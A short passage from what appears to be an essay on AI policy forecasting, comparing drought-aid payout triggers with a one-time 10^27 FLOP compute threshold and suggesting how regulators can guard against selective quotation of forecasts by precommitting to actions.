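Because droughts recur, aid agencies in these programmes can learn from false alarms and adjust the level at which they pay out. AI regulators can't do this with the first crossing of 10^27 FLOP, which will happen only once. They could learn more from forecasts of events that repeat, such as the number of new models above a threshold each year.

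Selective quotation is harder to prevent. It may help to put the range, the central estimate and the recommended actions in one short passage, so that anyone who quotes a single date is clearly omitting the rest. An agency can also commit to the actions before the forecast becomes controversial, just as a law can specify in advance what will trigger a review of its threshold. Then, even if a company told reporters that the crossing might not come until 2030, the agency would still have its access agreements by March 2027.
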